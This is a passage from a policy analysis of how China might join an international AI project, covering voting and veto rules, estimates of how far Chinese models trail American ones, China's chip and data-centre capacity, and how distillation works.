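Raising the threshold looks much easier than raising China's share. Petróczy points out that voting weights in general are hard to change because they usually reflect something else, such as money paid in, while the threshold does not. A threshold of 80% would leave every member's equity and profits unchanged. The United States and China could then each block a decision, and China's veto would no longer depend on whether the allies were united. In the four-bloc calculation, the United States and China would each have 37.5% of the power, and the allies and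 the countries in good standing would each have 12.5%. If the founders' test also applied, the United States, the allied bloc and China would have a third each.

A higher threshold for major decisions would not affect ordinary ones, over which China has no power as long as another member has more than half of the votes. Suppose the United States gave three points to China, leaving the United States with 49% and China with 26%. The United States would then need one partner to win a vote, and the other three blocs could outvote it if they united. China's power over ordinary decisions would rise from zero to 17%. The countries in good standing would also have 17%, with only 10% of the votes. The United States would lose half of its voting power by giving up those three points, which suggests that it would defend its majority harder than the two-thirds threshold.

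A veto also has limits that the index does not show. It applies only to decisions that come to a vote. It can stop the project from releasing a model's weights, for example, but it cannot make the project share a model with China or choose a Chinese company to build one.

Formal votes may be rare. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) notes that the World Bank seldom takes them and that the IMF's Executive Board tries to reach consensus. A Chinese delegate might therefore have more influence than a power index implies. But members negotiating a consensus know who would win a vote if the talks failed, and a country certain to lose that vote has little to bargain with unless it can threaten to leave.

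### Other ways of dividing the votes

Under a rule of one state, one vote, China would be formally equal to the United States. In a project made up of China and the nine founders, each member would have 10% of the voting power if all voted independently. But the other nine are the United States and its close partners, and if they voted together, China would be a dummy again. The rule would serve China better in a body with nearly 200 members, where it could look for support among developing countries. The United States has reason to dislike that version. Forethought notes that majorities in the UN General Assembly often outvote the powerful states, which anticipated this and made sure that the Assembly's resolutions would not bind them.

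A dual majority requires a proposal to pass two counts. The EU's Council normally needs 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the population. In a project of China and the nine founders, China would have about 65% of the population, so the population test would give it a veto. But under a further EU clause, a proposal that fails the population test still passes unless at least four members vote against it. This prevents the three largest countries from blocking decisions by themselves. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) notes that the clause has almost no effect on power indices in the EU. In an AI project with one very populous outsider, it would remove China's veto.

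The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, divides its Council into four chambers of states with similar interests. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the whole Council and at least a tie in every chamber. If an AI project adopted this rule and put the United States and China in a chamber of their own, China's lone objection would only tie the chamber and would not block a decision. China would have a veto only if the charter required a majority in each chamber.

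Charters can also combine weighted votes with vetoes. ITER, the international fusion project, requires unanimity on its budget and on amendments, so China can block these with 9.1% of the votes. Forethought reports that smaller intergovernmental organisations and those concerned with security are more likely than others to require unanimity, so a Chinese demand for it would not be unusual.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives the United States and China equal power. They are the only initial members of its Executive Council, which acts only when both agree, and each can also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the agreement. Any training run above the monitored threshold needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

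Parity suits a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training, because a training run does not start if the two inspectors disagree. In a joint laboratory, the same disagreement would halt the work that the members had paid for. Even under the treaty, a limit that the two countries cannot agree to lower would become weaker over time, because, by the draft's estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year.

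### The American majority and the problem of deadlock

MacAskill gives the United States 52% for feasibility. He thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is American domination, through private companies or a partnership with the government. An American majority also allows quick decisions. He accepts that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He leaves Taiwan off the list to make Chinese membership more likely.

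Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that weighted voting with supermajorities can preserve American dominance while giving allies real influence. This is a good argument about what Washington would accept, but it is much less informative about Beijing, which may see little difference between being outvoted by the United States and being excluded by it. Weighted voting gives allies influence because Washington needs some of their votes. Under the new charter, Washington would still need some of the other founders' votes, but in the stricter version it would not need anyone else's.

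The usual objection to giving China a veto is that it could paralyse the project in a crisis. Forethought describes the UN Security Council, where five countries hold vetoes, as a case of "gridlock by default". Petróczy measures how easily a body can act by the fraction of all possible coalitions that have enough votes to pass a proposal. In the four-bloc version of the charter, 6 of the 16 possible coalitions can pass a major decision at two thirds of the votes. At 80%, only 3 can, and the founders' test reduces this to 2. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because governments usually revise a proposal until enough of them will support it, but revision takes time, and a project in the middle of rapid AI progress may not have much.

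The danger of a deadlock depends on what happens while it lasts. If deploying a model requires a vote, a veto keeps the model out of use, which is normally the cautious result, but if shutting down a misbehaving model requires one, a veto leaves it running. Under the charter, deployment and the release of weights are major decisions, so a Chinese veto over them would mostly cause delay, which could still be harmful if a rival outside the project was catching up. Enforcement is also a major decision, and a veto over it would be much harder to defend because China could use it to protect its own violations. A charter could remove most of the objection by giving China a veto over deployment, the release of weights and amendments, but not over enforcement or emergency shutdowns.

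Drafters can also put a time limit on deadlock. Intelsat's 1964 rules lowered the threshold for some decisions after 60 days without agreement, so that the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let the head of the technical body tighten or loosen certain limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. China could probably accept 30 days of a change it opposed if the change affected only a limit on training. If the emergency power covered deploying a much more capable model, a month of deployment might make the later vote irrelevant.

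## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best Chinese models of 2026 were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones on broad tests of ability, but nearly level on some public rankings. The value of China's alternative to joining depends heavily on which measure is more accurate, because a country a few weeks from the frontier would give up much more by closing its own programme than a country that was falling further behind.

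### How to measure a lag in months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the American frontier. To make the estimate, CAISI compared models with different strengths on a single scale, which it borrowed from educational testing.

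Item response theory treats the models as students and the tasks in each benchmark, or standard test, as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*ⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ))

CAISI took 35 models' results on the tasks in 16 benchmarks and calculated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted them. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4 Pro scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

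CAISI scores models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's newest model at the time, scored 1260, and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so on a task V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

The research group Epoch AI scores models on a similar scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It calculates the lag for each day by taking the best Chinese score and counting back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model caught up with GPT-4.

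The American lead narrowed, then widened again. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP, puts the lead on the same index at about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and about 9 by November 2025.

### How a gap can be 2.7% and eight months at once

Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model was 2.7% ahead on a public leaderboard in March. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), the Index called the gap "effectively closed". Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* notes that the gap was once more than 30 percentage points.

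Much of the disagreement with CAISI comes from the choice of tasks. CAISI's own results contain both small and large gaps between the same two models:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
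| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score close to the maximum in mathematics and science, so even a much better model could lead by only a few points. Under the formula, if V4 Pro solves a task 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, a gap of 9 points. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 51 points on a task that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

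The measured gap also depends on whether a test is private, because developers can train for a public test, or accidentally train on its questions after people post them online. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. Two of the three largest gaps in CAISI's results are on at least partly private tests. The hacking challenges are public, though, so secrecy cannot fully explain the gaps. Chinese models also seem weaker at long tasks that require many correct steps.

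A percentage lead in ratings means very little unless the scale has a natural zero. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 58% on CAISI's scale but by 6% on Epoch's. A lead is easier to interpret as time. Epoch AI finds that the American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and the best models now score a little over 160. A 3% lead on Epoch's scale is therefore about 5 points, or four months of progress.

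### The lag during 2026

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

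On 16 July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It entered the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking in third place, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

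By scaling01's calculation, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis ranking but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis ranking, which also doesn't adjust for benchmark difficulty, so it is probably a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability. K3 ranked ninth on Epoch's scores as of 1 September, behind eight American models. Seven of those were already out when K3 appeared, so its lower position on Epoch's index mostly reflects different scoring rather than newer releases.

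The largest measured gap was in cybersecurity. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly gave K3 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs and asked it to build working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it in 20 of 41 cases on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the overall scores as 32.2% for K3, 76.2% for the American leaders and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

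The institutes also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven. The network had no active defenders, and the testers switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. The results were preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating came from a single benchmark, but its score of 0 out of 41 suggests that it had not matched the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in American models in April.

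No Chinese model in Epoch's data had overtaken K3 by 1 September. Epoch's measure of the lag grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model, so it had risen from 4.4 months at K3's release to almost six. Any single estimate therefore depends partly on when it is made relative to model releases.

The autumn estimates disagree. In October, China Daily reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had fallen to about 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put it at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, was more cautious, citing Chinese models' weaknesses in difficult reasoning and tool use. The SCSP report, published the same month, put K3 five points behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index, or about four months at the recent pace.

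By late November the news was worse for China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, which might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to computing power abroad. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. These are forecasts, and the company details come from anonymous sources. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, which it says performs like models about three or four times its size because of a new design.

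### Objections to CAISI's estimate

CAISI belongs to the department that wrote the new restrictions on China's access to chips, so a Chinese official has an obvious reason to distrust it. The private tests give the official more reason, because they show some of the largest gaps and outsiders cannot check them. CAISI replies that it chose its benchmarks before it knew the results. That rules out picking tests because DeepSeek did badly on them, but the tests could still favour the skills that American companies train for.

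Poor technical settings can also make a model look weaker than it is. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond. This is a good check on how the model was running, but GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test. The biggest gaps appeared on other tests, including long tasks, where the software around the model matters more. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used Z.ai's own mathematics prompt, which raised the scores by 5–10%. AISI concedes that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly.

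V4 Pro also may not have been the best Chinese model at the time. Epoch scores it at 149.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, at 151.0. The margins of error overlap, but K2.6's score implies a lag of about five to six and a half months instead of eight.

CAISI's result for V4 Pro is well supported. Epoch, which has no role in export policy, places the model within a point of GPT-5, the American model CAISI also matched it to. CAISI wrote that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. If that lead is stable, Chinese models are improving about as fast as American ones. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* misread the result to mean that Chinese models were losing ground.

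### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these estimates compare released models, and American companies have stronger unreleased ones. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it. According to scaling01, American companies are holding back their most capable models because the legal position on releasing them is uncertain, and their longer safety testing could add another month to the real lag. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, which would reduce the lag. Neither government can be sure how capable the other country's best model is, and Beijing has more to fear from a surprise.

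The lag also depends on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. It is usually measured as the time since American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. But a government deciding whether to wait needs to know how long its own companies will take to reach today's frontier. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of about nine to 14 months. So K3 could be five months behind by the first measure while China still had much longer to wait by the second.

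### What a lag of this size means for bargaining

A steady lag of about half a year gives China a good reason to wait. For most commercial work, a six-month-old model is a reasonable substitute for the newest one, especially if it is cheaper. One run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Access to the project's models would therefore be worth less to China than to a country with no strong AI companies.

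Whether China is projected to catch up also depends on the index. When scaling01 extended the trends, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis ranking but never did on Epoch's index. Beijing could reasonably cite the first projection and Washington the second, so published data could support the same mutual optimism that Fearon described in Russia and Japan before their war.

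A short lag also gives China leverage over a project designed to be able to slow down. If the project paused for longer than the lag and China carried on at full speed, China would take the lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap to estimate is the one that would exist if American companies slowed down. That gap depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, staff and data, and how much from American models and hardware. The project needs China's cooperation to pause for long if most of that progress is home-grown. But if most of it comes from the United States, China would slow down too and have much less leverage.

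Automated AI research could make a lead of the same number of months decisive. By scaling01's figure, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader six months ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long as its rival can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead would mean tasks 64 times as long. China might accelerate in the same way half a year later, but by then the United States could have used its advantage to cut off chips, secure its own systems against attack or dictate terms. The effect would be much smaller if research still had to wait for slow experiments or new data centres.

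Waiting is therefore attractive to China only until this acceleration begins, and Beijing may not know when that is. The first signs would probably appear in models that American companies use internally and Chinese testers cannot access. If China waited for a public release to confirm that it was losing, it would lose most of its bargaining power before negotiations began.

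## How far Chinese chips and data centres can close the gap

Chinese AI chips are years behind American ones, even though China's best models are only months behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Chinese developers have more computing power than that figure suggests because they also import, smuggle and rent foreign chips. The US government can restrict much of that supply, so the value to China of staying out of a joint project depends on how much of it China could replace.

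### From chip design to finished cluster

Huawei designs its Ascend chips but relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make them. SMIC cannot print circuits as fine as those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. SMIC has to use older machines and print each layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects this twofold difference to last through 2030.

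A designer can make up for coarser circuits by using a larger piece of silicon, or die, but larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of phone chips measuring 137 mm² work, the same defect rate leaves only 12% of 800 mm² AI dies working. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* says that SMIC's yields (the proportion of its dies that work) are poor and that phone processors made better business sense for its factories. Huawei gave its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, dies about 40% smaller than those of the previous model, the 910C, probably to improve yields.

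Memory is the tightest limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, a recent generation, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Citing Reuters, Popa (2026) reported in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that the company planned to start full production by the end of 2026 even though only 20–30% of its chips worked. South Korea's SK Hynix manages about 70%. Starting production at such a low yield is a sign of how short of memory China is, according to Hess (2026) in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite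 low yields amid tight domestic market*. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November, although Huawei was shipping some without naming a supplier.

Finally, thousands of chips have to work together in a cluster, which takes fast connections and software that keeps every chip busy. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

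Huawei's past output is a poor guide to what China can make alone. Most of the processor dies in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC through an intermediary, according to heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, and the chip's memory came from South Korea.

### Epoch AI's projection for Huawei

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's would have that of 23 million, so Huawei's total would be 3.8% of Nvidia's. At the ends of the confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, it would be 6%.

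Only about 240,000 of those Ascends would use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 would use slower, ordinary memory, and the rest would depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

Epoch AI estimates Chinese HBM production from the number of silicon wafers CXMT devotes to HBM each month, which SemiAnalysis expects to rise from 30,000 in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. It allows for defective memory and a five-month delay between wafer and finished chip. It then assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, adds memory from a smaller supplier, and calculates how many Ascend chips the total could support. It makes a similar calculation for Nvidia.

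On this estimate, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a combined gap of about 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap falls to 11 times, but Nvidia gets nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so the combined gap is still about 100 times. Nvidia's better chips offset most of what China gains from making more memory.

The estimate that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's comes from matching each one with its rough equivalent. The best version of the Ascend 950, due in late 2026, has half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the B200, which arrived in late 2024.

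Huawei announced a faster schedule in September. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports a planned cluster of 15,488 chips with 120 exaflops of computing power, or 7.7 petaflops per chip. That is nearly four times the Ascend 950's figure, if both refer to the same low-precision arithmetic. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) accounts for the new schedule and still estimates Nvidia's total output in 2026 at about 25 times Huawei's.

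Other assumptions matter more:

| Change to the 2028 estimate | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| None (Chinese HBM only) | 1% |
| Twice as much computing from each gigabyte | 2% |
| Output measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic | 3% |
| Smuggled HBM equal to ten times Huawei's domestic supply | 11% |
| Very fast memory expansion to 2030 | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

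The second row comes from simple doubling, and the others are from Epoch AI. Epoch AI considers the smuggling case implausible because that much HBM would cost over $40 billion. The last row overstates Huawei's position because it compares two different years. If Nvidia's output kept doubling annually, roughly its pace in these estimates, Huawei's share in 2030 would be only 3–4%.

Raising CXMT's yields from 25% to 70% would nearly triple the usable memory from each wafer. But the 2028 estimate already assumes that yields improve, so output could exceed it by less than the current low yields suggest.

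Huawei and Nvidia also account for only part of their countries' chip output. If other Chinese designers used the rest of CXMT's HBM as well as Huawei, China's output in 2028 would be about 50% higher than Huawei's alone. Including other designers raises the American total by more. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice Huawei's expected output for the whole year.

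### How much computing power China already has

Annual output is a poor measure of the chips a country already has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, a smaller share than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about 14% of a world total of 20 million.

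| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The two estimates differ mostly because they count different things. The 5% figure covers only the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies own, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. Removing smuggled chips, rented chips and the products of smaller Chinese designers from ChinaTalk's total leaves about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, or 5.8% of the world total. This is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's models need, also came to about 2.8 million.

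Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a third figure for China's share of AI computing power since 2022, about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. It counts chips by location, regardless of who owns them, using customs records and domestic production. It also estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using the 660,000 estimate in ChinaTalk's calculation would raise its total to about 3 million.

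Measuring China's chips in H100-equivalents may understate what China can do. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export controls, and these count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. But according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models because it has plenty of memory bandwidth.

### The largest data centres

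A large stock of chips is less useful for training if it is scattered across small sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on its roofs, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that calculated how much power the computers inside could use. They estimated which chips each building contained from Huawei's sales four months before it opened.

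The estimate for Horinger was about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Of the other Chinese sites the researchers reviewed, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Huawei's Horinger data centre reached that size two years later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 1 had passed that level by February 2025, so the delay would grow from two years to three.

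Gerke reported in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek plans a much bigger project, a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DT chips. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI projects for Horinger's next building, a gigawatt would run about 560,000 chips. That is more than the 320,000 that Huawei is likely to make in 2026, and the finished cluster would still have only about a quarter of Colossus 2's present capacity.

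### The case for a faster catch-up

Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Much of this is due to a pause in official Nvidia exports, but it gives Huawei a large home market. Demand there is so strong that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide. Heavy use should also improve Huawei's software, because developers who cannot get enough Nvidia chips have to find and fix its faults. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware has improved a lot since DeepSeek's failed run.

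Smaller chip designers are improving too. Iluvatar CoreX reported that its new chip beat Nvidia's H200 on selected measures (DIGITIMES, *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power*, 2026). The worldwide memory shortage has also given CXMT much higher profits to spend on HBM (Wang, *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage*, 2026). CXMT can't use those profits to buy equipment that export controls forbid, but it can fund more attempts with the equipment it has.

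Huawei's best way to make up for weak chips is to connect more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that the extra chips more than make up for the weakness of each one. But CloudMatrix uses about 560 kilowatts of electricity, almost four times as much as Nvidia's system, for about 1.6 times the computing power by Cottier and Bye's conversion rates. Huawei's next system joins 8,192 chips, though it cannot connect all of them to one another at full speed. Large clusters can compensate for slow chips, but they require more chips, which is a problem when supply is short.

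China can probably supply enough electricity. It is on course to nearly double its data centre capacity within five years, much of it in the rural west, according to The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026). According to a 2025 comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power after 2030, when it may have its own advanced lithography machines and American companies may be short of power. This is the most plausible route to parity, but it will take years, and until then China has too few chips to use its spare electricity.

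Rented chips are the quickest way to fill the gap. They are the largest item in ChinaTalk's estimate and include some of Nvidia's best products. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use them for large training runs because of the delay in sending data abroad, but this is unconvincing because the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the same data centre during training.

The United States has now moved to close this route. Since 19 November it has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that rents Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), works out at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. If China lost all its rented capacity, ChinaTalk's total would fall from 2.8 million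 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents.

The restrictions may be enforced more loosely than they are written. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one supplier, Megaspeed, to avoid a "blow up" with China. Beijing could therefore hope to negotiate some of the access back.

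### How long parity would take

The time to parity depends on the starting gap and on how much faster China grows. If the United States has *R* times as much computing power and China's yearly growth factor is *r* times the American one, parity takes

ln *R* / ln *r* years

The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If American output grows at that pace, *r* = 2 means that Chinese output grows fivefold a year.

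| Starting point | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei at 4% of Nvidia's output | 7.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| Huawei at 1% of Nvidia's output | 11.4 years | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |
| Chips in China and the US (10% and 72%) | 4.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.8 years |

The last row assumes that the whole stock grows at these rates, which is harder than raising one year's output.

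None of these rates matches current growth. SemiAnalysis' figures for 2025 imply that Huawei made about 550,000 H100-equivalents that year, so the 880,000 expected in 2026 would be only 1.6 times as many. That growth is slower than the world market's, and at that rate China would never reach parity. The projection for Chinese HBM is slightly better, because Huawei's share doubles between 2026 and 2028. If the share kept doubling every two years from 1% in 2028, China would reach parity in about 2041.

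### Whether the chip gap favours waiting or settling

If chips were all that mattered, China should settle early, because its negotiating position would be weaker in 2028 than it is now. Its stockpile of foreign memory chips is running out, and its rented computing capacity is at risk. Even if domestic production expanded very fast, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only a few percent of Nvidia's.

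Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind US developers with perhaps a seventh of the world's computing power, so Beijing may reasonably believe it can manage without parity, at least until AI research is automated. The side with more chips could then run more AI systems as researchers. Waiting would also give Huawei time to improve its chips. It plans to start stacking processor circuits in 2030, which would fit more transistors into each chip without finer printing. Nvidia is likely to do the same with better circuits in 2028, so Huawei would also need other advances to close the gap.

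An offer of chips could make China more or less willing to accept a junior role, depending on the conditions attached. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, so the shipment would roughly double China's present stock. Chips supplied without conditions would improve China's position outside the project and make waiting more attractive. If China could get them only by joining, they would be a strong reason to accept a junior role, provided Beijing relaxed its own limits on buying American chips.

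Chips inside China would also be worth more to a distrustful government than the same capacity in an American data centre, because Washington could not switch them off as easily. Their relative value would soon fall, however, because three million H200s equal about 13% of Nvidia's expected output in 2026 but only about 3% in 2028. China would need a continuing supply, which the United States could stop at any time.

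## How distillation and open weights shorten the lag

Chinese developers have stayed about half a year behind American ones despite having far fewer chips, partly because of distillation, which here means training on the answers of American models. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated their lag at three to six months and said it could grow to nine if they lost distillation completely. This second-hand estimate implies that distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months. When Chinese companies then publish their models' weights, every other developer and government can use those models.

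### How distillation works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving each possible next token a probability. To distil a model, a developer collects answers from a stronger model, the teacher, and adjusts a weaker one, the student, so that it becomes more likely to write those answers. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training reduces

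−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The student learns from every step of the answer, so a worked solution is more useful than a bare result.

Distillation saves the most attempts on problems that the student model rarely solves. For example, a student might need 200 attempts, on average, to produce one good solution to learn from, while a teacher model may supply one on its first attempt. The teacher can also grade the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes some traffic in which DeepSeek used Claude this way.

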